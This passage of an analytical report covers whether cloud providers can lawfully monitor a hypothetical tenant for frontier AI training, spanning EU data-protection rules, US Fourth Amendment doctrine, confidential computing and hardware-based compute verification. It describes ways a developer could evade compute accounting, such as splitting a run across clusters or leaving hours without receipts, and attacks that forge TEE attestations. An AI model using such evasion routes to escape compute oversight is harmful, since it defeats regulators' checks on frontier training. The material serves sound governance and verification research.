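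Looking for unusual logins after a billing dispute would probably pass, because the customer would expect it. Building a history of each engineer's work to identify frontier training probably would not, because the link to account security is weak and the result could expose the engineers' employer to an investigation. Deleting names would improve the safeguards but would not change the purpose.

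If the provider decided the new use was compatible, it would have to tell the engineers before starting. It could not make this decision for T's training data, because only the controller can change the purpose.

### The Microsoft 365 case

European regulators have shown how they treat a cloud contract that is vague about the purposes of data processing. In May 2021 the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) began investigating the European Commission's use of Microsoft 365, office software that runs in Microsoft's cloud, to check whether the Commission had followed his earlier recommendations on Microsoft's products.

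On 8 March 2024, the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) found that the European Commission had broken the data-protection rules for EU institutions through its use of Microsoft 365. The Commission's contract did not specify clearly enough which personal data Microsoft would collect and for what purposes, according to the EDPS's *European Commission's use of M365 infringes data protection rules* (2024). ITPro's *European Commission falls foul of data protection regulations over Microsoft 365 use* reported that several of the breaches concerned "all processing operations" that the Commission carried out with the software, and so affected a large number of people.

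The EDPS ordered the Commission to correct its contract and stop unlawful data transfers by 9 December 2024. The Commission and Microsoft both challenged the decision in court, according to Digital Watch's *EU reviews Microsoft 365 data compliance*, but they also changed their arrangements. In *Closure of enforcement proceedings in the Commission's use of Microsoft 365*, Wiewiórowski (2025) acknowledged amendments to the data-protection terms and ended the proceedings on 11 July 2025. *European Commission brings use of Microsoft 365 into compliance* (Ísland.is, 2025) reports that, among other improvements, the Commission had explicitly specified the types of personal data and the purposes of processing.

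The case concerned office software and a public body, so it doesn't bind the regulator that would deal with T. But the rules on purposes and instructions are almost the same in the GDPR. A clause that let T's provider use "service information for compliance and safety" would have much the same defect as the Commission's original contract. The EDPS took action against the Commission, as the customer, because he supervises EU institutions and not Microsoft. A German regulator could pursue T as well as the provider, so T has its own reason to insist on a precise clause.

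### Whether EU law makes cloud providers monitor

A duty under EU law to inspect customer workloads could supply the legal obligation that Article 6 requires, but neither the Digital Services Act (DSA) nor the AI Act currently creates such a duty.

The DSA, Regulation (EU) 2022/2065, governs companies that carry or store other people's information. Article 8 stops governments from imposing a general obligation on them to monitor that information or to look actively for signs of illegal activity. The Act's preamble names cloud computing as an example of hosting, which means storing information at a customer's request, so the ban probably covers the files on T's rented disks. Renting out processors is harder to classify because computation isn't storage, but T's cluster provides both computation and storage.

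The Court of Justice applied an earlier version of the ban in *SABAM v Netlog* (2012). A Belgian music-rights society wanted the social network Netlog to filter everything its users stored, at Netlog's expense and without a time limit. The court held that national judges could not order this. A law that made cloud companies scan every tenant's disks for training scripts would be open to the same objection.

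Article 8 would probably allow a law that required cloud providers to add up chip-hours. The totals come from the provider's own meters, and T never asked it to store them. Frontier training is also lawful, so counting chip-hours is not a search for illegal activity. Article 8 also allows orders about a specific case.

The ban restrains governments and does not stop a provider from voluntarily checking its customers. Under Article 7 of the DSA, a provider does not lose its liability protection merely because it looks for illegal content in good faith. Article 7 does not, however, give the provider a legal basis under the GDPR.

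If T puts its model on the EU market, Article 53 of the AI Act requires T, as the developer, to keep technical documentation that states how much computation the training used and how long it took. The Commission can demand these documents from T. The Act does not require a company to identify or report frontier training merely because it rents out the machines. Article 25 does require suppliers of certain tools and services for high-risk AI systems, such as recruitment software, to agree on sharing information, but the information goes to the system's maker, not a regulator.

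The European Commission proposed the Cloud and AI Development Act in June 2026, and two members of the European Parliament presented a draft report on it in November. According to Matheson's *European Parliament Presents Draft Report On The Cloud And AI Development Act* (2026), their priorities are more data centres, common standards for sovereign clouds and investment in European capacity, and do not include monitoring what tenants train.

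### A lawful check for Tenant T

The provider should begin with totals for the whole cluster: the number and type of chips, the hours T had them, their power draw and the volume of traffic. It should leave out user IDs, internet addresses, file names and job names when it creates the record, because replacing them with codes later would still leave it with personal data. Daily figures are enough to estimate T's computation. If the provider also wants to look for the repeating pattern of training, it can analyse more frequent readings automatically and keep only the result, without linking the readings to the login history.

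The provider can then ask T's business contact to declare what T is training and on what scale. The contact's name and replies are personal data, but the provider can process them on the basis of its legitimate interest in managing the contract. It should tell the contact why it is asking and who will see the answer.

If the declaration and the totals disagree, T can instruct the provider in writing to produce further readings. The instruction should name the data, the period, the purpose and the deletion date, the kind of detail that the Commission's contract with Microsoft lacked. T would remain the controller, and its engineers' names would still be unnecessary.

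An auditor appointed by T could settle the remaining doubt by reading the model's parameter count and the number of training tokens in the training settings. These are enough to estimate the computation, so nobody has to open the training text, which contains many personal details. If the settings and logs contain an engineer's name, T can remove it before showing them to the auditor.

The provider can give T a signed statement of T's chip-hours, which T can add to its technical documentation and show to the Commission if asked. If T refuses to cooperate, the contract may allow the provider to suspend the service or decline to renew the reservation. The provider can do either without learning anything more about T's engineers or the people in T's training data.

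## What changes when a government orders the monitoring

If a US provider searches Tenant T's stored files on its own initiative, it may break its contract with T, but it does not violate the Constitution, because the Fourth Amendment's ban on "unreasonable searches and seizures" binds only the government and those who act for it. If Congress ordered the same search, the provider could count as the government's agent, and T could argue that the search was unconstitutional without a warrant.

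The Fourth Amendment can apply to a private company's search when the company acts for the government. Otherwise, the police could avoid the amendment by having companies search for them. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court reviewed federal rules that required railways to test crews for drugs and alcohol after serious accidents. It treated the tests as government searches, even though private companies carried them out. It also applied the Fourth Amendment to tests that the rules permitted but did not require, because the government had removed the legal obstacles to them and made plain that it wanted the results. A law that only encouraged cloud companies to look for frontier AI training could therefore raise the same problem as an order.

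A government order does not by itself make a search unlawful. The Court upheld the railway tests, although they required no warrant, because an impaired crew could cause great loss of life.

### When a company becomes the government's agent

Much of the recent law on this subject comes from prosecutions over child-abuse images. Email and storage companies compare customers' files with digital fingerprints of known images, and federal law requires them to report what they find to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC). Defendants have argued that the companies were searching on the government's behalf.

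Lu explains that the Supreme Court has not provided a clear test for such cases. The federal appeals courts, most of which cover a region of the country and are known as circuits, have developed their own:

| Appeals courts | What they ask |
|---|---|
| Fifth, Ninth and Eleventh Circuits | Did the government know of the search and accept it, and did the company intend to help the government rather than serve its own ends? |
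| First Circuit | How far did the government instigate or control the search, and whom did the company mainly aim to help? |
| Sixth and Eighth Circuits | Did the company perform a public function, did the government compel the search, or did the two cooperate? One "yes" is enough. |

In *United States v. Miller* (2020), the Sixth Circuit held that Google was not a government agent when it matched digital fingerprints. The law required Google to report abuse images it knew about, but not to look for them. In *United States v. Bebris* (2021), the Seventh Circuit accepted Facebook's bare statement that it had its own business reason to look, and Microsoft's explanation that such images could seriously damage its reputation.

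A cloud provider would find it harder than an email company to show an independent reason for examining T's work. Any email company would want to get rid of child-abuse images, whereas a cloud provider earns money from large training runs and usually does not forbid them. Lu found no public sign that the leading providers examine the details of the models their customers train. If they started doing so after a law required it, a court would probably conclude that the law was the reason.

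The provider could cite its acceptable-use policy as evidence of a private motive, but T's training does not violate that policy. A business motive might not be enough anyway. Lu notes that a company with an economic purpose can still be a government agent, and that courts have said little about searches with mixed motives. A provider that had started its checks before any law existed, and had recorded why, would be in a better position.

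### Files that only a machine has flagged

Officials may repeat a search that a company made for its own reasons, but they may not extend it without a warrant or some other justification. In *United States v. Jacobsen* (1984), Federal Express employees had opened a damaged package and found bags of white powder. Federal agents could then look at what the employees had already seen.

Courts disagree about how this rule applies when only software has examined a file. In *United States v. Ackerman* (Gorsuch, 2016), AOL's filter stopped an email because it identified one of four attached images as child pornography. Courthouse News reported that AOL's staff never viewed the attachments, but NCMEC opened the email and all four of them. The Tenth Circuit held that NCMEC was part of the government for this purpose, partly because federal law gave it special duties in handling reports, and that its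 search went further than AOL's.

The Ninth Circuit also ruled against the government in *United States v. Wilson* (2021), because nobody at Google had viewed the images before an officer did. The Second Circuit agreed with the Ninth in *United States v. Maher* (2024). But in *United States v. Reddick* (2018), the Fifth Circuit held that an officer who opened a matched file merely confirmed the match. The Sixth Circuit reached a similar result in *Miller*, reasoning that Google's matching was reliable enough that the officer learned nothing new.

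T would have a good argument even in the Fifth and Sixth Circuits. Two different files are very unlikely to share a fingerprint, as the Tenth Circuit (2025) noted, so a match means the file is almost certainly a copy of a known image. But a classifier that labels T's power draw as training only estimates a probability, and nobody outside T has seen the script. An official who opened the script would learn the model's size and purpose, which the classifier did not detect.

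### Bills, meter readings and files after *Chatrie*

These limits protect T only if T had a right to privacy in the information. The Tenth Circuit (2020) noted that its first *Ackerman* ruling had left open whether the third-party doctrine applied. Under that doctrine, people generally lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they voluntarily give to others. The Supreme Court applied it to cheques and deposit slips in *United States v. Miller* (1976) and to dialled telephone numbers in *Smith v. Maryland* (1979).

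In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court refused to apply the third-party doctrine to seven days of phone location records, even though phone companies had made the records for their own purposes, such as finding weak spots in their networks. The Court reasoned that the records revealed a great deal about a person's life and that people could hardly avoid creating them.

The U.S. Supreme Court extended this protection in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026). After a robbery at a credit union in Virginia, police used a warrant to make Google search for phones that had been within 150 metres. Google supplied anonymised records for 19 users, then records of further movements for nine of them, and finally three names, including Okello Chatrie's. On 29 June the Court held that obtaining such records is a search, even if they cover only two hours. It left a lower court to decide whether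 the warrant was valid.

The ruling better supports protecting T's files than its billing records. The majority compared the location records to emails, documents and photographs, which a user "reasonably views as his own" even when Google stores them. T's scripts and model weights seem to fit that description, whether or not T has encrypted them. But the case was about individuals' phones, and the comparison with documents was not the question before the Court.

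Gorsuch, by then a Supreme Court justice, agreed with the result but relied on property rights, which may suit a company better than arguments about personal privacy. He noted that Google, in its agreement, called the data the user's information, let Chatrie edit or delete it, and promised to protect it from unauthorised access. Cloud contracts give T similar rights over its content.

T's reservation, bills and machine hours are closer to bank records. The provider creates them to run its business, and T knows this. Lu also expects them to fall outside the Fourth Amendment, by analogy with internet addresses and the sender and recipient lines of emails. *Chatrie* did not overrule the bank-records case, and courts still apply that case's doctrine to some digital records. Fallon, a lawyer at Robinson+Cole, cites a 2025 decision in which Pennsylvania's highest court held that users generally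 have no reasonable expectation of privacy in unprotected Google search records.

The law is less certain for second-by-second readings from T's chips. *Carpenter* protected records that companies had made for their own purposes, so calling the readings business records does not settle the matter. They reveal more about T's work than a bill does, but they would not track anyone's movements, and renting a cluster is a commercial choice in a way that carrying a phone is not. T would probably lose an argument that the readings are protected, although Justice Alito complained in his *Chatrie* dissent that the majority had drawn no clear boundary around the doctrine.

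### Lu's case against reading content

Lu argues that a monitoring law becomes harder to defend as it moves from figures the provider already has to content it cannot read. Her reasoning has six steps:

1. Customers cannot easily claim privacy in figures such as processing power and training time, which providers already record in the ordinary course of business.
2. The First Amendment protects freedom of speech, including the freedom not to speak. But under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the government may make businesses disclose plain, uncontroversial facts if this is not unduly burdensome. Reports of compute figures would probably qualify.
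3. A judgement about whether a model could help with malicious activity is not purely factual, so courts might review a duty to report it more strictly.
4. A provider that examines content only because a law requires it is probably acting for the government.
5. Customers who encrypt their content can reasonably expect it to stay private, even though a provider stores it. Forcing the provider to open it may therefore be an unreasonable search.
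6. If the provider cannot read the content, it would have to write software to defeat its own protections. Code can be speech, and this code would contradict the provider's promises to customers. The government would need a compelling interest and a narrowly drawn rule, and a way into every customer's data would be too broad.

The first two steps are well supported. The third gained support in 2024, when the Ninth Circuit ruled in *X Corp. v. Bonta* that parts of a California reporting law were probably unconstitutional. Those parts required social media companies to tell the state how they defined and handled matters such as hate speech and misinformation, and the court regarded these disclosures as opinions on contentious subjects. An estimate of T's computation requires an assumption about utilisation, but it is not an opinion on a contentious subject.

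The sixth step is the weakest. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment covered encryption code that a law professor wanted to publish. But a decryption tool inside a data centre would instruct machines, and several scholars think that purely functional code is not protected speech. Lu replies that cloud companies' encryption also expresses their public position on privacy. If a company could resist any product change that contradicted its advertising, however, many ordinary regulations would be open to challenge.

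Apple objected in 2016 when the FBI wanted it to write software to bypass the security of a gunman's iPhone. The FBI got into the phone by other means, so the courts never fully resolved the dispute. A 1994 US law requires telephone carriers to build wiretapping capability into their networks, but not to decrypt customers' messages when they lack the key.

### Encryption, consent and business records

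Orin Kerr, a law professor, argued in 2001 that encryption cannot create a reasonable expectation of privacy. He compared it to writing in a foreign language, which does not stop the police from finding a translator. In his view, the Fourth Amendment governs how officials obtain a message, not whether they understand it. Lu cites commentators who reply that an encryption key is more like a lock, because outsiders cannot learn or guess it as they could a language.

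Kerr's argument would help officials who had lawfully obtained an encrypted copy of T's disk and decrypted it. It would not entitle them to take the copy or to make the provider open the files for them. After *Chatrie*, T can also argue, without relying on encryption, that its files are private, which makes Lu's fifth step easier to defend than when she wrote.

The government could argue that T had consented through its contract. Voluntary consent removes the need for a warrant, but courts disagree about whether accepting terms of service is enough:

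- In *United States v. Bohannon* (2020), a federal court in California held that a Microsoft customer had consented to a search of his stored files by accepting the company's terms.
- In *United States v. Warshak* (2010), the Sixth Circuit held that emails remained private even though the internet provider's terms allowed it to access them.
- In *United States v. DiTomasso* (2014), a federal court in New York found consent only where the terms made clear that the company would actively help the police.

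Kerr argues that terms of service should be irrelevant to consent, which favors the customer. His argument is weaker for T than for someone who clicks through a form, because T's lawyers would negotiate the contract. A clause permitting inspection of T's files could well count as consent, but a clause limited to usage data would not cover them. If a statute made every provider insert an inspection clause, T could argue that it had no real choice.

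The government would not need T's consent for compute reports if it could treat them as ordinary business records. In *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974), the Supreme Court upheld rules that made banks report domestic cash transactions above $10,000. A duty to report reservations of more than a certain number of chips would be very similar.

The provider also has rights in its own records. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Court struck down a rule that let police inspect hotel guest registers on demand, because hotels could not ask a neutral decision-maker to review a demand before facing a penalty. A law that lets officials demand a cloud provider's records should allow for such a review.

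The government would need a different defence for opening content. It might compare the search to the railway tests and argue that public safety justifies acting without a warrant. Courts also allow some warrantless inspections of closely regulated industries, but in *Patel* the Court said it had recognised only four: liquor sales, gun dealing, mining and running a car junkyard. AI development is unlikely to qualify as a fifth. The safety argument is more plausible, so Lu is right to say only that compelled access *may* be unconstitutional. An ordinary criminal warrant would be hard to obtain for lawful training, because it requires probable cause to believe that the search will find evidence of a crime.

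### Four possible mandates

Suppose T is an American company and Congress is considering four mandates. The table ranks them from least to most legal risk.

| Mandate | What the provider would do | Main constitutional objection | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report reservations above a size | Report T's name and its 16,384 chips | Little, if the provider can contest a demand for more records | Low |
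| Report known training runs | Report what T has declared or staff have learned | The report might require an opinion about the model | Low to moderate |
| Scan for training runs | Run a classifier on T's power, traffic and hardware counters | The provider becomes a government agent, and detailed readings might be private | Moderate, or high if the scan reads files |
| Open training data | Read T's dataset | The government is compelling a search of private content | High |

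The provider could comply with the first mandate using its order records. The threshold should be a number of chips or a fixed formula, so that the provider can report a fact without guessing what T intends.

A duty to report known training runs does not require a search either. Lu puts the US Commerce Department's 2024 proposal on foreign customers in this category because it would not have made providers look for training runs. But the proposed duty also depended on what a model might be able to do, which raises the First Amendment problem in her third step. The provider could more safely report that T had declared a run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP. If an engineer had learned about the run from a log while repairing a fault, officials could not use the provider's report to justify opening the rest of T's files without a warrant.

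A scanning mandate would probably make the provider a government agent under the Fourth Amendment. The mandate would easily meet the Sixth Circuit's compulsion test, and in the Ninth Circuit the provider would struggle to show that it had its own purpose for scanning. Agent status would matter only if the scan revealed something the customer could reasonably expect to keep private. Chip-hours and total power draw are probably not private in this sense, but a program that read the customer's scripts would be searching content, even if no person saw them. Congress could reduce the risk of an unconstitutional search by limiting the scan to cluster-wide readings and prohibiting access to files.

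The fourth mandate compels a search of the material T has the best claim to protect. It would be riskier still if T had encrypted the dataset and the provider had to build a way in. It might also achieve little, since T's training text would not show how much computation the run had used.

A customer's nationality could affect whether a monitoring mandate survives a constitutional challenge. In *United States v. Verdugo-Urquidez* (1990), the Supreme Court held that the Fourth Amendment did not protect a Mexican citizen's homes in Mexico from a search by American agents. It is less clear whether a German company could invoke the Amendment for files on servers in the United States. A mandate limited to foreign customers might therefore survive more easily, although an American provider could still assert its own rights over its records and speech.

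T would want to challenge an inspection mandate before it took effect, because excluding the evidence from a criminal trial later would be of little use to T. T would not be on trial, and officials would already have seen its files. Courts can also admit evidence from an unconstitutional search in criminal trials if officers relied in good faith on a warrant or statute. The U.S. Supreme Court did not decide whether that exception applied to Chatrie.

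## What confidential computing hides from the provider

A tenant can prevent the provider from reading its files, even if the contract or a court would allow the provider to do so. Ordinary encryption protects files on a disk and data crossing a network, but not data in use, because a processor has to decrypt data before it can compute on it. Confidential computing is meant to close that gap by keeping the memory encrypted, even from the provider's hypervisor. The hardware sets aside a protected area, called a trusted execution environment (TEE), and decrypts data only inside it.

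The hardware signs an attestation showing which software has started and in what mode. T can check this from outside before sending anything secret, so T doesn't have to take the provider's word that the protection is switched on.

### How a protected workload starts

Suppose T rents a server with an Intel processor and Nvidia chips. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) and Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* describe how the hardware protects such a machine. The later steps below follow a standard for releasing model weights, which the company OPAQUE published in September 2026, according to Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026).

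1. During manufacture, Nvidia fuses a private signing key into each chip. Software, firmware and the server's operator never see it. Intel's processors have signing keys of their own.
2. The provider starts T's virtual machine in protected mode. The processor encrypts the machine's memory with keys that the hypervisor never holds.
3. As the software loads, the processor measures it by calculating a short fingerprint, which would change if anybody altered the software.
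4. T's key server issues a random challenge that it uses only once, so nobody can answer with an old report. The processor and the AI chips sign reports tied to that challenge.
5. The key server checks the signatures, makes sure that nobody has revoked the certificates behind them, and compares the fingerprints with the ones T expects.
6. If everything matches, the key server sends T's decryption key, sealed so that only that virtual machine can open it. The machine decrypts T's data and saved weights, and the work begins. If anything differs, T keeps the key.

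The provider runs the server that hosts the workload but never receives the key, as long as the customer, or someone the customer trusts, runs the key server. If the provider ran the key server, it could change the conditions for releasing the key.

Nvidia describes attestation as typically a one-time event at startup, so T learns little from it about the sixth week of a run. Attestation also identifies the software but not what the software is used for. If T's servers launched Linux and a common training program, the attestation report would be the same whether T trained one model or fifty.

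### Which chips have this protection, and what it costs

Early forms of confidential computing protected only the main processor and its memory, which did little for large training runs because most of the calculation happens on AI chips. Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions* now lists three supported generations of chips, Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin. T's H100s are Hopper chips, and Nvidia's confidential-computing mode can attest them even though its fleet-monitoring software cannot.

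Hopper's standard mode protects a single chip. Another mode covers the eight chips in a server but doesn't encrypt traffic on the fast links between them. Blackwell servers encrypt those links for groups of up to eight chips. In the Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack of 72 AI chips and 36 CPUs forms one protected area. A cluster of T's size would need 2,048 eight-chip servers or 228 of these racks.

MarketBeat's *NVIDIA Unveils AI Agent Servers and SpaceX Orbital Computing Platform at GTC* reports that Nvidia makes more than 1,000 of the racks a month, and that Amazon and Google Cloud use Vera Rubin systems in production. Production use does not mean that either company rents them out with the protection switched on.

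Nvidia advertises up to 98 percent of normal speed with confidential computing turned on. In its own test, which served a trained model with 397 billion parameters on Blackwell chips, throughput fell by 1 to 7.5 percent, depending on how many requests arrived at once and how long they were.

Training slows down more. Asad and Grunseid trained models on eight B200 chips, which are also Blackwell, with the protection on and then off. For a model with 41 billion parameters, the protection made each step 13 percent longer, at 15.8 seconds instead of 13.95. A model that used only some of its parameters at a time slowed by 11 percent. When they trained the first model with 8-bit numbers, the protection made steps 24 percent longer. The arithmetic ran at its usual speed, and the delay came from encrypting what the chips sent one another. Both work for Confidential.ai, which has an interest in the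 technology. They assumed the protection was secure and measured only how much it slowed training.

If T lost 13 percent, it would need about $9 million of extra machine time to finish the same work, at the $2 per chip-hour assumed earlier. The extra cost could be far higher because T's model would be spread over many servers. Normally a network card reads directly from an AI chip's memory. Asad and Grunseid report that confidential mode blocks this, so the data have to pass through the processors of both servers over an encrypted channel. In their tests, that channel carried about 10 gigabytes a second per chip, while H100 clusters commonly give each chip a network port five times as fast. Asad and Grunseid did not measure training across servers. A newer hardware standard should eventually allow direct transfers inside the protected area, but the system they used did not yet support it.

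So T could protect a few servers today without much trouble, but protecting all 16,384 of its H100s during one training run would be a serious engineering project. Nvidia is clearly aiming at such customers. On 21 October 2026 it introduced Confidential Bare Metal, which lets frontier developers run sensitive work in other companies' clouds on dedicated physical servers that the developers operate and verify themselves, according to Sina's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026).

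### Keeping the provider's staff out by design

Providers also sell arrangements that keep their employees away from customer content but that customers cannot verify through the hardware. The AI cloud company CoreWeave described several in an October 2026 announcement. Customers can keep the keys to their stored data and approve each request for access by support staff. CoreWeave does not yet offer protection for data in use, but plans to, starting with selected bare-metal servers.

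The best-known design without operator access is Amazon's Nitro System, a set of separate components that took over much of the hypervisor's work. According to Lu's summary of AWS's description, staff cannot reach data on a server's own storage, they do maintenance through a small set of commands that cannot read customer data, and no operator can bypass this restriction. In 2023 AWS promised in its Service Terms that its personnel have no technical means of reading content on Nitro machines.

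That year the security consultancy NCC Group published a review that AWS had commissioned. It compared the design with AWS's claims, including that no employee can log in to the underlying server, that no administrative command gives access to customer content, and that the system logs every use of those commands. NCC Group found no gaps in the design that would undermine the claims. A design review cannot establish that every server in T's data centre still follows the design three years later. NCC Group also did not look for evidence that an employee had ever read a customer's files.

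Nitro and confidential computing differ in whom T has to trust. With Nitro, AWS designs the components, writes their software and decides when to change it, so T relies on AWS and its reviewers. With confidential computing, T relies on Intel or AMD and on Nvidia, and can withhold its key if the report looks wrong. AWS also offers attestation through Nitro Enclaves, sealed compartments within a virtual machine, but *Beyond Training* (2026) classifies these as protecting only the main processor. The same survey found that Amazon's and Google's hosted model services, Bedrock and Vertex AI, do not offer customers protected execution through their interfaces. A tenant that sent questions to a model on either service would still rely on the provider's promises.

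### What the provider still sees

The table assumes that T rents infrastructure, runs its own key server and has protected every machine.

| Information | Provider's view | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| T's identity and payments | Visible | The provider has to know whom to bill |
| Number and type of chips | Visible | The provider supplies them |
| Length of the reservation | Visible | The provider meters it |
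| Power draw | Visible | The meters are outside the protected area |
| Traffic volumes, and which servers communicate | Visible | The provider's switches deliver the encrypted data |
| File and job names | Depends on T | The provider sees names that T gives to its storage or scheduling service |
| Detailed profiling of the chips | Hidden | Confidential mode disables the profiling tools |
| Training code and settings | Hidden | Readable only inside the protected area |
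| Training data, prompts and outputs | Hidden, unless T sends them out unencrypted | Readable only inside the protected area |
| Model weights | Hidden | Readable only inside the protected area |

The provider also keeps control of the machines. Nvidia's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* notes that its protected containers do not protect against attacks on availability or secure networks and storage outside the protected hardware. A provider that wanted to stop T could still switch off the servers. The same document says that the company running the hardware cannot assume a tenant's workload is harmless, and the encryption that protects an honest tenant makes that harder to check.

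T can also give information away by accident, for instance in a log attached to a support request.

### Published attacks and the manufacturers' replies

All of this hardware is in the provider's own building, which gives the provider the physical access needed for TEE.fail, an attack that researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue and elsewhere published in October 2025. Schneier (2025) writes in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that the attacker needs both physical access to the server and control of the core of its operating system. The researchers used the attack to extract secret keys from fully updated Intel and AMD machines, in some cases including the keys that sign attestations (The Hacker News, 2025). Anyone with such a signing key can produce a valid-looking report for a machine that has no protection.

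Nvidia's protection failed along with the processors'. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025), published a few months earlier, had explained that Nvidia's protection relies on a protected virtual machine on the main processor. According to SecurityWeek, the TEE.fail researchers used this dependence to defeat the AI chips' attestation as well, and could then run AI workloads without the protection that the attestation reports described.

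Two other attacks from 2025, WireTap and Battering RAM, also needed physical access but worked only on servers with an older type of memory. Intel acknowledged in *TEE.fail* (2025) that the new research extended to its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon processors and to Xeon 6. It did not promise a fix, because it considers physical attacks of this type outside what its technology is meant to prevent. AMD took the same position and planned no firmware update, according to a forum post, *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*.

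Schneier rejects that defence because customers buy these products to protect data from people with physical access. He seems right when the threat is the cloud provider, as it is for T. The provider guards the building, its staff can open the servers, and it normally controls the operating system beneath T's virtual machine. Intel's position makes sense if the company guarding the building is trustworthy and the attacker is outside it.

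A 2026 attack called Fabricked required no physical access to the server. Tom's Hardware reports that researchers presenting at the USENIX Security conference showed how a malicious cloud host could use it to read and change the protected memory of virtual machines on AMD processors, and forge their attestations. The attack exploited the way the processor routes memory while starting up. It worked every time and required no program inside the victim's virtual machine. Flaws of this kind are usually easier to fix with an update than physical ones, and a tenant can refuse to send keys to machines with old firmware.

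A provider can therefore accurately say that it has no key, that its normal tools cannot read T's memory, and that it would have to attack its own servers to do so, but "we cannot look" claims too much. The barrier is still substantial. An engineer could not read the memory out of mere curiosity, and a company that deliberately attacked its own servers to read it could not easily explain that as maintenance.

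But T could not rule out such an attack from the reports alone. Help Net Security points out that a valid signature looks the same whether the key is still in the hardware or an attacker has copied it. If T's key server gives every machine the same key to the stored data, one compromised server might be enough to expose all of it. T can reduce the damage by giving each machine access only to what it needs. It can also ask for outside inspections of the site and for records of who opened which server.

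### Proving the size of a run without revealing it

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes how a developer could use a trusted execution environment (TEE) to prove to a regulator that its total training compute stayed below a threshold, without revealing the data, the weights or the model's design. In April 2026, the paper concluded that the method needed more research before regulators could rely on it for AI chips.

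The limits T might have to prove it stayed within vary widely. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals connected with international agreements on AI, four of which set numerical limits. One would ban training above 10^24 FLOP and another above 10^25, so T's expected run of about 5 × 10^25 FLOP would be illegal under both. The other two would allow the run with a licence or monitoring, since their bans start at 10^27. One of these would also ban speeds above 10^19 operations a second, which T's cluster exceeds at its rated speed of 1.6 × 10^19 but not at 40 percent utilisation.

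A protected component could count the operations on each chip, but *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) warns that a trusted count from one chip may not give auditors enough information about a run that uses thousands. Someone has to add the counts together and show that they belong to the same model.

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) sketches a way to do this. A shared log records each chip's operations, measured from hardware counters, the code it runs or its power use. T could get around this by training half of its model on another cluster, loading the unfinished weights here as if they were ordinary data, and presenting a log that covered only the second half. The design therefore also records the size and a fingerprint of all incoming data. A log for a million sources would take about 30 megabytes. An inspector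 could then ask T to explain a file the size of a large model. Nobody has built this for a cluster, and the log alone would not show that the file contained weights.

A developer can also try to prove that it did not carry out a large run. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) calls the method compute accounting. The developer produces verified receipts for all its work, then shows that none of the work contributed to a forbidden run and that the total matches what its data centres could have done.

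T's reservation contains about 35.4 million chip-hours. If receipts covered 92 percent of them, the other 8 percent could provide at most 10^25 FLOP, even if every chip ran at its rated 16-bit speed. That would just about rule out a separate hidden run above the European threshold on this cluster, but not a hidden contribution to a model that appeared in the receipts. If T had receipts for a run of 8 × 10^24 FLOP, another 2 × 10^24 from the uncovered hours would bring the model to the threshold. The receipts would also have to show where each model's starting weights came from, and T would need similar evidence for any other cluster it used.

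### What the prototypes prove

The prototypes of 2025 and 2026 deal with related properties, not with total training compute:

- *Attestable Audits* (2025) proves that a particular safety test ran on a particular model inside a TEE and gave a particular result. The owner of the model does not have to show it to the auditor. A public log stores the signed evidence, so that a user can later check that the model answering a question is linked to the one that passed.
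- *PAL\*M* (2026) uses an Intel-protected virtual machine and an H100 to attest operations on large models, and the datasets and settings that go into them. Its fingerprinting method still works when a dataset is too large to keep in protected memory and the program reads it in random order.
- *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) is meant for AI chips that have no protection of their own. A protected area on the main processor holds the model and repeats a random sample of the chips' calculations to catch cheating. The resulting certificate concerns differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much a model can reveal about any one person in its training data.

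The method in *PAL\*M* comes closest to what T needs. If protected software could attest that T had trained a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, it could apply the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token and report only that the total was below 10^26, so the regulator would learn neither the parameter count nor the token count. The method in *Towards TEE-Certified DP*, which repeats a sample of the declared calculations, could suit a cluster whose chips are hard to protect together, but it does not show that the chips did nothing else.

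In all these schemes, a verifier has to trust that the manufacturers have kept their signing keys safe and that nobody has extracted one from a server. The measured program must also count correctly, so both sides need to examine its code. Finally, the list of chips must be complete, since an unlisted machine produces no receipt. The provider's order book can help check the list, because it records every chip that T rented.

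When T rents its servers, physical attacks are less of a problem for proving something to others than for hiding files from the provider, which has the servers in its possession. If T has to prove something, T is the party under suspicion, and it cannot walk into the data centre and open a machine as a developer that owned the building could. This advantage disappears if the provider helps T to cheat, which it has a motive to do because it earns money from the run.

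Another approach avoids cryptography. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests connecting chips in small groups of, say, 128, with only slow links between the groups, to make a large training run take perhaps 100 times as long. An inspector would check the cables without needing to see any code or data. If T had said that it only served a finished model, 128 groups of 128 chips would be fairly persuasive evidence for that claim, because a tenant that wants to train one large model has no use for such a cluster.

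### Whether protected training is undetectable

Encrypting T's memory doesn't hide its reservation or bills from the provider, which can still estimate that T has enough computing power to pass the European threshold. If encryption slowed the chips by 13 percent, the estimate for 90 days would fall from about 5 × 10^25 FLOP to 4.5 × 10^25. A larger slowdown in communication between servers would reduce it further, but T would have to lose four-fifths of its expected speed before the estimate fell below 10^25.

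The physical signs of training should mostly remain detectable too. Asad and Grunseid found no increase in energy use, and chips in protected training drew somewhat less power because they spent more time waiting. The chips still alternate between calculating and exchanging results, but each cycle takes longer. A classifier tuned on unprotected machines might need new examples, and it would have to use external meters if the provider could no longer read the chips' own counters.

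Confidential computing hides the details that would show whether T reached California's threshold, such as its number format and the size of its model. These details make little difference to whether the provider should suspect large-scale training.

### Whether the provider's ignorance is credible

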